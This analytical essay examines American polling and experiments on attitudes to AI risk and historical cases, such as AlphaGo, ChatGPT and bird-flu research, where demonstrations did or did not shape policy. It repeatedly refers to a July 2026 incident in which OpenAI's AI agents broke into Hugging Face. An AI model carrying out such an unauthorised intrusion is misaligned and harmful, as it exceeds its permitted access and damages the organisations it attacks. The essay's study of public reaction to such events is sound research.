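Pew finished its survey just before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but Quinnipiac, which interviews random samples by telephone, asked one question both before and after the incident. In March, 55% of 1,397 adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In Quinnipiac's September poll (2026), 53% did. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults for the later poll, on 24–27 September. With samples of this size, a difference of less than about five points could easily be chance.

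The share expecting more harm than good rose 11 points in the year before the break-in, from 44% in April 2025, and did not change in the six months around it. But the question was a poor one for detecting the effect of a cyberattack, because someone horrified that AI agents attacked a company might still expect them to make no difference to her own day.

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos instead ask about AI's impact on society. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of 1,277 adults in September thought the impact was negative, up from 36% in August. Both polls took place after the break-in, and a three-point difference could be chance. But 39% was higher than every earlier reading since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March, including those from before the break-in, which is weak evidence of a small rise.

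The clearest shift is in concern about AI ending the human race. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026. The share of conservatives hardly changed. The table also includes Quinnipiac's question about building an AI data centre in the respondent's community.

| Question | Before the break-in | After the break-in |
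|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
| Would oppose a local data centre (Quinnipiac) | 65%, March 2026 | 72%, September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race: liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end the human race: conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

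A 19-point rise is too large to be sampling error, but it happened over three years, and the break-in came near the end of that period. A March 2026 YouGov poll gives some indication of the timing. It found that 46% of Democrats were concerned about the possibility that an unnamed "technology" would end the human race. Anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that a technology will. So if Democrats answered consistently, no more than 46% of them feared AI in particular in March, and much of the rise among liberals must have come later. This is weak evidence, because liberals and Democrats aren't the same people and respondents don't check their answers for consistency.

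Even if the rise came after March, the break-in may not have caused it. In September the heads of leading AI companies publicly called for slower development, and a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence. In the Reuters poll, 69% of respondents had followed the news about companies wanting to slow down. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half of the respondents to a Politico poll that month thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill everyone really believe it, while 26% thought such statements were marketing. Only a randomised experiment could separate the effect of the incident from that of the warnings.

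The break-in also doesn't seem to have made autonomous AI the public's main fear. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, compared with 33% who were more concerned about AI agents doing harm on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans still worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

### A party divide

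Liberals and conservatives presumably heard about the same incident and warnings, but only liberals' concern about extinction was much higher than in 2023, when conservatives had been slightly more worried. As late as October 2025, Travis M., writing for the website Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no significant effect on people's overall concern about AI.

By September 2026, several polls showed a partisan gap in concern about AI, though its size depended on the question. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. A few days later, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious.

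President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk and made AI development central to his economic policy. People often follow their party on contested subjects, so his dismissal may have led Republicans to discount the news and Democrats to take it more seriously. If this untested explanation is right, a demonstration's effect depends on who comments on it. But even among Trump voters, 44% wanted to pause AI development, so the public is far from split along party lines.

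### Jobs, electricity and daily use

People also came to dislike AI more for reasons that have little to do with demonstrations. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share of workers worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. In a CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 adults in May, most Americans, younger and older, also expected fewer jobs.

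Fear for jobs could explain why young people's views of AI have soured so much. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Over the last year of that period, the share of that age group expecting job losses rose from 62% to 75%. But job fears don't explain everything. YouGov found that the share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell from 48% to 31% between August 2024 and June 2025. That period overlaps with the six months in which negative views of AI's effect on society rose by 13 points.

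Opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% to 72% between March and September 2026, the only clear change among the comparisons in Quinnipiac's polls. In March, 72% of opponents cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of these reasons depends on how capable the models are. A poll quoted in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 29% of voters were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job losses.

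People were also using AI more. The share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026. In YouGov's June 2025 poll, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to have a positive effect on society, nearly twice the share among all Americans. If using AI makes people like it, as seems to have happened with undecided Danes, the growth in use should have improved opinion. Opinion got worse, so either something else outweighed the effect of use, or the frequent users already liked AI before they started using it often.

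In Quinnipiac's March poll, 50% of people who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited, at 44% compared with 12%. These people may simply have stronger feelings about AI, which a question that makes them choose between excitement and concern would not show.

### What the wording does

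In three 2026 polls, most respondents said AI was moving too fast, but the results can't show a trend because three different pollsters produced them, with their own samples and ways of asking. The share was 59% in a Fox News poll in January. It was 71% in an Economist/YouGov poll in May, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports a figure of 64% from an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

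Offering a middle answer makes a large difference. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and in 2026, 52% chose that answer while 39% said it did more harm. Quinnipiac reports only more harm, more good and no opinion, and 55% said more harm in March. Quinnipiac also asked about the future and people's own daily lives, while Gallup asked about society in general.

The differences are widest on extinction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In September, 63% of the Politico sample saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. Later that month, 73% told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. The break-in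 happened between the first poll and the other two, but the change in question wording alone could explain the difference, since people can reasonably be concerned about extinction without thinking it likely.

The word "concerned" also mixes how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be, and it doesn't show how AI compares with other dangers. In a follow-up poll in April 2023, YouGov found that nearly half of Americans were concerned about AI ending the human race, but at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people. In March 2026, YouGov asked about any technology, not just AI, and a total of 41% were concerned, slightly below the 43% who had been concerned about AI alone in June 2025. Some respondents were probably expressing general unease more than an opinion about extinction.

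### Worried, but voting on something else

Large majorities want the government to do more about AI, and they already did before the summer of 2026. In Quinnipiac's polls, 69% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI in April 2025, and 74% did in March 2026. In September, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. The two questions are too different to compare. Support for more regulation was already at nearly three-quarters in March, so a frightening incident had limited room to raise it.

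People also support slower development by wide margins. In September, 55% told Reuters and Ipsos that a slowdown would be good, and 13% said it would be bad. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. In Quinnipiac's poll, which offered more choices, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

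Few people decide how to vote based on AI. In the poll that Jain describes, only 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. Although 27% thought extinction from AI was likely, nearly all of them, a quarter of all voters, left AI off their list. These voters may have thought the danger was distant or that voting couldn't affect it. Or they may have picked "likely" without really believing it, in which case the headline figures overstate how worried people are.

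Jain's poll ended about a month before the break-in. By the autumn, AI had become a prominent issue in the midterm elections, and many candidates from both parties were campaigning against its expansion. Claims Journal attributes this to data centres and fear of job losses.

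## Does telling or showing people what AI can do change their views?

Polls could not separate the effect of the Hugging Face break-in from the effect of the warnings around it, but randomised experiments can test such influences one at a time. In experiments so far, people who read about AI's dangers have usually become slightly more worried, while people who used a chatbot have become less worried. The effects on what they wanted government to do were small or inconsistent, and the one team that checked again two months later could no longer detect any.

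### Forecasts of job loss

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses. Depending on the group, the date was 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth group read no forecast. Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own jobs and other people's, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

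UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that the three forecasts, taken together, raised concern about unemployment caused by technology but did not change support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. Nearer dates generally had no more effect than distant ones. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), perhaps because people found it more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. This is weak evidence that the 2060 forecast had a larger effect than the others, since one group's result can be statistically significant while another group with almost the same answers falls just short.

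The university describes the overall increase in concern as modest and gives no figure. Given the size of the sample, a large effect on policy views is unlikely, but a small one is quite possible. Suppose the four groups were equal in size and 64% of people already supported some policy. A comparison of everyone shown a forecast with those shown none would then have had almost a 90% chance of detecting a rise in support of seven percentage points, but less than an even chance of detecting a rise of four.

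Menon and Zhang asked whether people worry more about a risk that seems closer in time, but an earlier date may not make a risk *feel* closer. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments, on science funding and satellites, in which personalised stories made distant policy risks feel close. Nobody appears to have tried such stories with AI risk.

### Headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested messages closer to recent expert warnings. Their three experiments in 2024 had 10,800 American and British participants in total. Some read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of *The New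 York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results.

The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale it was 0.31, but this was no longer significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. The five-point question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" the harm, so it mixed beliefs about capability with perceptions of risk. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

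The experiments found no consistent sign that such warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, though critics often argue that they do. Participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had read.

### A politician's speech

The largest experiment did find an effect on policy views. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, conducted in October and November 2024. Most participants read a short statement about AI and automation by a fictitious politician. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted growth and promised to promote the technology. A balanced version combined the two. Participants could not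 continue until they correctly answered questions about what they had read.

In the control group, which read no statement, 64% thought politicians should intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. But all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for specific policies on regulation, redistribution and education. Thinking about AI as a political subject may have made people want government to do more in all three areas.

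Participants could also sign a real petition on Change.org. The pessimistic statement did not make them more willing to sign one, and the other two made them about three points less willing. Across the whole sample, about 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did.

### Using ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) tested the effect of using AI for office tasks, rather than reading that it can do them. In July 2023, the researchers asked 1,041 working-age adults in the UK to improve a rude and badly spelled email, judge which of two essays was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged a random 504 of them to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Everyone then answered questions about their jobs, AI and government.

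| Statement | Agreed, without ChatGPT | Difference among those assigned to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| I am likely to lose my job to someone better with technology | 9.2% | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| AI, software or a robot is likely to replace me | 19.1% | −2.7 points (not significant) |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points |
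| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points |

Using ChatGPT did not make people fear more for their jobs or think worse of AI, though Haslberger and colleagues had predicted both. It did make them less keen on policies to limit AI, by slightly more than Battiston's pessimistic statement made people keener on intervention.

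The fall in the number who saw AI as a threat to humanity is surprising, because correcting an email provides little evidence about whether AI endangers human survival. Some participants may have had an exaggerated idea of what AI could do, and become less afraid when they saw its limits. When asked to write about AI and the labour market in their own words, the ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about the technology's limitations. But the vast majority of those who used it also rated it useful, so they may have come to like a tool that had just helped them. If so, they were wrong to fear AI less for that reason, because a system can be both helpful and dangerous, and other demonstrations could mislead people in the same way.

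The undecided Danes who became more positive about AI after trying ChatGPT had chosen to try it. In this experiment, people were randomly assigned to use it, and attitudes still improved.

Participants assigned to ChatGPT also became more supportive of government training for anyone who wants it, by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. The increases in support for a job guarantee (0.14) and unemployment benefits (0.13) were only marginally significant. Haslberger and colleagues think participants expected to benefit from AI themselves but worried about other people. In the version published in 2025, they make the narrower claim that using AI strengthens support for "activating" policies, which help people into work.

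The social policy results warrant caution for two reasons. First, participants judged essays for and against a universal basic income, and those in the ChatGPT group could ask it to assess the arguments. Its answers could have influenced what they said about welfare soon afterwards. Second, support for unemployment benefits rose by 0.28 points among men but fell by 0.29 among women. Men made up about two-thirds of the sample, so the average effect would be roughly zero in a population with equal numbers of men and women.

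All the participants had ChatGPT accounts, and three in ten used it every week. Only about one in six of the adults YouGov approached had an account. People who had never seen a chatbot might have reacted more strongly. The tool was also primitive by today's standards, and someone who watched a current AI agent finish a day of her work in an hour might not be reassured. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), the researchers expect that workers may feel more threatened as AI improves and companies use it more widely.

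### The missing experiment

No randomised experiment appears to have measured how people respond to a real demonstration of a dangerous capability, such as a recording of an AI agent breaking into a computer system. Researchers have tested responses to forecasts, headlines, speeches and a helpful chatbot.

The closest substitute is an experiment by Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues describe briefly. Workers watched videos of a language model performing the most frequent core task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. This was a full capability demonstration, although it showed a danger to workers' jobs rather than their safety.

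Evidence about policymakers is scarcer still. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI (*In shaping AI policy stories about social impacts are just as important*, 2024). Some emails told a story, for instance about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others offered expert information, and a control version only introduced the think tank. Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely than the control group to click on a link, register or attend, and expert information was just as effective.

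The Williams story is the closest this research comes to showing an AI incident to people who can change the law. But other stories in the experiment were about competition with China, and emails about ethics drew no more engagement than emails about economics, so there is no sign that incidents attract more attention than other topics. Clicking on a link also doesn't show what a legislator believes or how she will vote. Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states that had not yet legislated on AI, most plausibly because legislators there were still looking for information. Legislators in 2026 have heard much more about AI and might pay less attention to such an email.

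### Why policy views moved so little

People may already have believed what the researchers told them. Before reading anything, 66% of Battiston's participants expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. The pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists, and the optimistic one reduced it only among pessimists, roughly as expected if prior beliefs were limiting the effects. Prior beliefs therefore explain much of why warnings about jobs have modest effects on worry. They do not explain why Menon and Zhang's participants became more worried but kept the same policy views. Haslberger and colleagues cite earlier studies by Zhang in which information about automation similarly changed people's factual beliefs but not their preferences.

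Distrust is common enough to be a plausible explanation. In a survey of five countries, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that 42% of people thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*). But people who distrust a message should ignore it altogether, and Menon and Zhang's participants became more worried. Also, the statement that had the largest effect on demand for intervention came from an invented politician, and politicians are not highly trusted. Distrust may well still explain why the 2026 forecast did so little. To find out, researchers would have to give different groups the same forecast attributed to different sources.

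The experiments show little sign of a ceiling effect, in which support starts too high to rise much, although Trippenbach and colleagues say that much research finds the public broadly in favour of strong AI regulation. Demand for intervention rose from 64% to about 71% in Battiston's study. In Haslberger's study, government training started as the most popular of the three social policies, at 4.13 out of 5, and also gained the most. Menon and Zhang's policies ranged from basic income to limits on automation, and support for all of them is unlikely to have been close to its maximum already. A ceiling may be more of an obstacle now that a large majority of Americans want more regulation.

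The remaining explanation is that people don't see how a given policy would deal with the risk. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work partly for an advocacy group that wants to mobilise the public, noticed in focus groups that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. This would explain why Menon and Zhang's forecasts, which described a problem, had no effect on policy views, while Battiston's pessimistic statement, which also promised government action, had some effect.

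It would also explain why views change on some policies and not others. A person who has just watched AI do her job can easily see how restricting AI would help her, whereas the benefit of redistribution is less direct. Anelli's videos affected views on restricting AI but not on redistribution. In an experiment in Spain by Gallego and colleagues, which Haslberger and colleagues also review, information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating people who lose out from it.

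Two results don't fit the explanation that people fail to connect the risk with a policy that would reduce it. Menon and Zhang asked about limiting automation, where the connection is obvious, and support did not rise. Battiston's pessimistic statement included a promise to protect workers, yet it raised support for redistribution no more than the optimistic statement did. This is still the best of the four explanations, because only it can account for people becoming more worried without changing their policy views. A direct test would give some people evidence of a danger, some a description of a policy that would reduce it, some both and some neither. If the explanation is right, the two together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects.

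All four explanations assume that demonstrations influence policy views by making people afraid. Haslberger's results call this assumption into question, because participants became less afraid of AI and no more worried about their own jobs but still wanted more government training.

### What a short experiment cannot show

Most of these effects may not last. Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of their participants again about two months later and found no difference between the groups in demand for intervention or for any specific policy. With that sample, they could easily have missed an effect half as large as the original one. There was also plenty of competing news, including Donald Trump's win in the US election and the collapse of the German government, but a real demonstration would have to compete with other news too.

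Repetition might make the effects larger or smaller. People who hear about a new AI incident every month may start to see a pattern, or they may get used to such incidents. None of these experiments exposed people to AI news over weeks or months, and adding up the effects of single messages would assume that the tenth message has as much effect as the first.

A national event differs from these treatments because everyone hears about it at once. People discuss it with their families, party leaders tell them what to make of it, and it may displace other news. An experiment in which people read alone for ten minutes includes none of this. It also usually measures what people think about AI when asked, whereas a national event may matter mainly by getting them to think about AI unprompted.

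Researchers can't keep news of a national event from a control group, and many participants in a test using an account of the Hugging Face break-in today would already know about it. Researchers could instead recruit a panel in advance and, when the next incident occurs, pay a random half to follow the coverage closely for a month. Surveying everyone before, just after and six months later would show whether attention to a real incident changes perceived risk, and whether any change lasts. The comparison would miss any effect the incident had on both halves equally, such as turning AI into a partisan issue.

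## When have demonstrations changed policy?

Some governments acted within days of an AI demonstration. Their actions are a matter of public record, whereas experiments and polls measure what people want from government. Political scientists have spent four decades studying why some events lead to new policies and most don't, but they usually study events such as oil spills and earthquakes rather than AI demonstrations.

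### Focusing events and policy streams

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in a 1984 book on how problems reach a government's agenda. He described three streams that mostly run independently. The problem stream consists of the conditions competing for officials' attention, and the policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have worked out. The politics stream covers who holds power, what organised interests want, and what officials take the national mood to be. A new policy becomes possible when the streams come together during a short "policy window". Often a "policy entrepreneur", someone who has favoured a proposal for years, presents it as the answer to whatever has just happened.

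*From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a later refinement by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, who split the window in two. During the agenda window, advocates attach a proposal to a problem. During the decision window, they have to win over party leaders, avoid vetoes and secure enough votes. An event can open the agenda window without opening the decision window.

*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives the disaster researcher Thomas Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event. It is sudden and fairly rare, and it does harm, or reveals possible harm, to a particular place or group. Officials and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which events will have much effect. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock and led to the US Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School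 shootings also get a great deal of attention but don't often change the law, because rival sides put forward many competing explanations and remedies. DeLeo and colleagues add that windows for policy change tend to open as experience of a problem accumulates, and seldom because of a single event.

A demonstration that harms nobody can still meet Birkland's definition, because revealing a possible harm is enough. But his account suggests that the effect will usually be weak, because there are no victims to testify, no damaged coastline to film, and often no existing rule that has visibly failed. The lack of victims matters less in Kingdon's account, since a focusing event can also be "a powerful symbol that catches on". In his account, the demonstration only draws attention to a problem, and the response depends on which proposals are ready and who is in power. So the same demonstration should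 lead to different policies in different countries, each similar to something people were already recommending.

Kingdon's account is hard to refute, because a researcher who looks long enough can find an old proposal resembling almost any new policy. Signé lists this among the main criticisms of the account. It also helps to ask whether governments were already about to adopt the proposal. If they were, the demonstration may have changed little.

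### AlphaGo and the rush to catch up

On 17 March 2016, two days after AlphaGo won its last game against Lee Sedol in Seoul, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on the country's AI industry by 2020. President Park Geun-hye told a hastily arranged meeting of officials and experts that AlphaGo had been a wake-up call, according to HeraldK's *Park to set up science and technology council to overhaul R&D*. She called for faster innovation, an overhaul of regulation and timely help for private research centres. Six large companies, including Samsung and Hyundai, agreed to join a new research initiative.

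The trade ministry acted even sooner. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent* reports that the ministry met AI specialists on 14 March, with one game still to play. It promised to ease regulations drastically and raise yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion won to 20 billion. The government also planned a committee on ethical problems and fears about jobs, but it treated these concerns as obstacles to the spread of AI, not as reasons to slow it down.

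Given the timing, the match almost certainly prompted the announcement. The World Bank's *What is Korea’s Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes the science ministry's new AI strategy as a response to "soaring public attention". *New Scientist*, quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal*, reported on the day of the last game that watching Lee lose had put the nation into shock. But officials could hardly have designed a multi-year spending programme in two days. ETNews reports that the science ministry had decided to "speed up" its work on an "Intelligence Information Society", which implies that some of this work was already under way. The match probably influenced when the government acted and how much it promised more than what it chose to do.

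The announcement committed public money but imposed no restrictions. The research institute opened in October 2016 and a long-term national plan followed in December, according to a presentation by SPRi, a South Korean software policy institute. Parliament impeached Park that month over a corruption scandal unrelated to AI, but the spending continued under her successor, whose government announced an AI budget of 2.2 trillion won in May 2018, OpenGov Asia reported. DeLeo and colleagues warn that new laws after an event don't prove that policymakers learned from it, since many just send more money to existing institutions. The same caution applies to South Korea's spending after AlphaGo.

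China's national plan took longer, and AlphaGo's part in it is less clear. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017, according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The plan came sixteen months after Lee's defeat and two months after AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion, Ke Jie. Two professors who had advised the government on AI told *The New York Times* that the Go defeats played a role in the plan's ambitions, according to Quartz's *China got a wake-up call on AI*. The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018) more cautiously describes the decision to write a plan as "catalyzed in part" by Lee's defeat.

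Much of the plan has older origins. Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, proposed a large state AI programme in 2015, and The Diplomat notes that the eventual plan resembled his proposal. The State Council also made AI a priority of its "Internet Plus" programme in July 2015, eight months before the match. In *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China* (2020), Wu, Lu and Zhu, who were involved in the plan, date it 2015–2030, which suggests an early start.

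*China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) explained the plan within days of its release without mentioning AlphaGo. Creemers traced the plan to the habits of central planning. Triolo and Graham Webster thought the science ministry, which was losing influence, had pushed for the plan in order to stay relevant.

Other countries' plans also make AlphaGo look less decisive. SPRi's presentation lists a Japanese AI strategy council set up in April 2016 and a US research plan published that October. Few Americans follow Go, so the governments writing AI strategies that year were responding to something broader, probably the rapid progress of neural networks in general. China would most likely have produced a plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps later or with less interest from its leaders. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) dates the leadership's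 close attention to AI to 2017, not 2016.

The plan gives ministries targets up to 2030, when China is supposed to be the world's main centre of AI innovation, but it is not a law. In November 2017 the science ministry announced a 27-member committee to advise on carrying out the plan, according to CSET's *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. The plan's main purpose was for China to catch up in AI and then lead, though it also called for regulations, ethical norms and "safe, reliable, and controllable" development.

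Neither government took AlphaGo as a reason for caution. South Koreans had watched a foreign company's program beat their champion, and ETNews cited an official estimate that the country's AI technology was 2.6 years behind the leaders. Rauchfleisch and colleagues explain such reactions by suggesting that impressive feats draw attention to a technology's potential, while severe accidents draw attention to its risks.

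### ChatGPT and the first attempts at restraint

ChatGPT was also impressive, but this time governments tried to restrain AI as well as promote it. Italy's data protection authority was among the quickest to act. At the end of March 2023, four months after the launch, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI blocked the service there for about four weeks while it changed its privacy information and age checks. The regulator could act quickly because it was enforcing an existing privacy law.

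Hatz and colleagues report that members of the US Congress proposed 181 AI bills in 2023, up from 88 in 2022. State legislators introduced 191, more than five times as many as the year before, and enacted 14. The number of bills overstates what Congress did, because members can introduce bills that have little hope of passing. In Herweg's terms, ChatGPT had opened an agenda window but not a decision window. In January 2025, Hatz and colleagues wrote that the country still had no comprehensive AI law and that Congress was unlikely to pass one because its members could not agree.

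Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act of May 2025. It requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-generated ones. Teenage girls whose classmates had made fake nude pictures of them were among those who campaigned for it. Birkland's account fits this law well, because the victims were identifiable and hardly anyone wanted to defend what had happened to them.

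Public attention may also matter less than the number of bills suggests. According to Signé's summary, a 2024 study by Daniel Schiff found that attention to AI on social media led Congress to pay more attention to it, but only when people discussed its economic side, not its ethics.

President Joe Biden, who could act without Congress, signed an executive order on 30 October 2023 that, among other things, required companies training the largest models to notify the government and share their safety test results. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen AI-generated pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard voice cloning, which can imitate someone from three seconds of speech. Biden had also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain, which Reed said gave Biden plenty more to worry about. It is unclear how much any of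 this contributed to the order.

Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than fifteen months. His administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's government had set up to test models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in April 2021, with rules that depended on what a system was for, such as screening job applicants. A chatbot that people can use for almost anything does not fit well into rules like these. National governments had noticed this problem before ChatGPT launched, and their drafts from late 2021 and 2022 discussed general-purpose AI. The position they adopted on 6 December 2022, six days after the launch, left much of the detail to the Commission.

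In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and added duties for companies that build the underlying models. That November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those duties with voluntary codes, partly to protect European start-ups such as the French company Mistral. The final law kept binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also document how their models work. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The duties began to apply in August 2025.

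Legislators would probably have written some rules for general-purpose AI anyway, but ChatGPT made them stricter and more specific. The timing helped because legislators could amend a pending bill, whereas two years later they would have had to reopen a finished law.

Britain convened the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the EU signed a declaration that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not binding. Further summits followed in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and safety became less prominent. The Paris meeting in February 2025 was called the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration. The most durable result of that period in Britain is a government body that tests models. It began as a taskforce in spring 2023, became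 the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and is now the AI Security Institute.

South Korea responded to ChatGPT with a law. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, combines 19 bills and sets up an AI safety institute while also supporting the industry, according to the OECD (2026). In *Why South Korea's AI Basic Act looks unfinished on day one*, Yoo (2026) writes that legislators drafted it in the wake of the "ChatGPT shock", partly inspired by the EU's law. Yoo calls the process rushed, though parliament passed the act more than two years after ChatGPT came out. That was much slower than the response to AlphaGo, when the government pledged a trillion won within two days.

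### Bird flu in ferrets

A well-documented demonstration of a dangerous capability outside AI took place in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. The natural virus had killed more than half of the several hundred people known to have caught it, but it very rarely passed from person to person. The experiments hurt nobody, and the US government had helped to fund both.

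Fouchier described his results at a conference in Malta that September. In December, a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details of the methods. The board had no power to compel them, but they held the papers back while the argument continued. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted about a year.

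At the end of March 2012, the US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern, meaning research that people could easily misuse to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to review the projects they funded that combined any of 15 pathogens and toxins with any of seven kinds of experiment. The advisory board had proposed a very similar list of experiments in 2007, but the government did not adopt it for almost five years. This closely fits Kingdon's account, because the proposal was already finished when a problem arose that officials could not ignore. The board reversed its advice the same week the policy was issued, after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both in full by the end of June.

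In February 2013 the US health department added special conditions for funding experiments that might make H5N1 spread between mammals. In October 2014 the White House went much further and stopped new funding for research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. That summer, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had mishandled live anthrax, possibly exposing dozens of colleagues, and the agency had disclosed that it had contaminated another flu sample with H5N1. Nobody fell ill, but a group of scientists who had long criticised the ferret experiments used these accidents to argue for a halt.

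The accidents did not involve the ferret viruses. By Birkland's account, they should still have mattered more than the demonstration because they exposed a failure in existing safeguards, and it seems they did. But without the earlier dispute, the White House might have responded to the accidents only by improving laboratory procedures. This sequence supports the finding that opportunities for policy change arise as experience accumulates.

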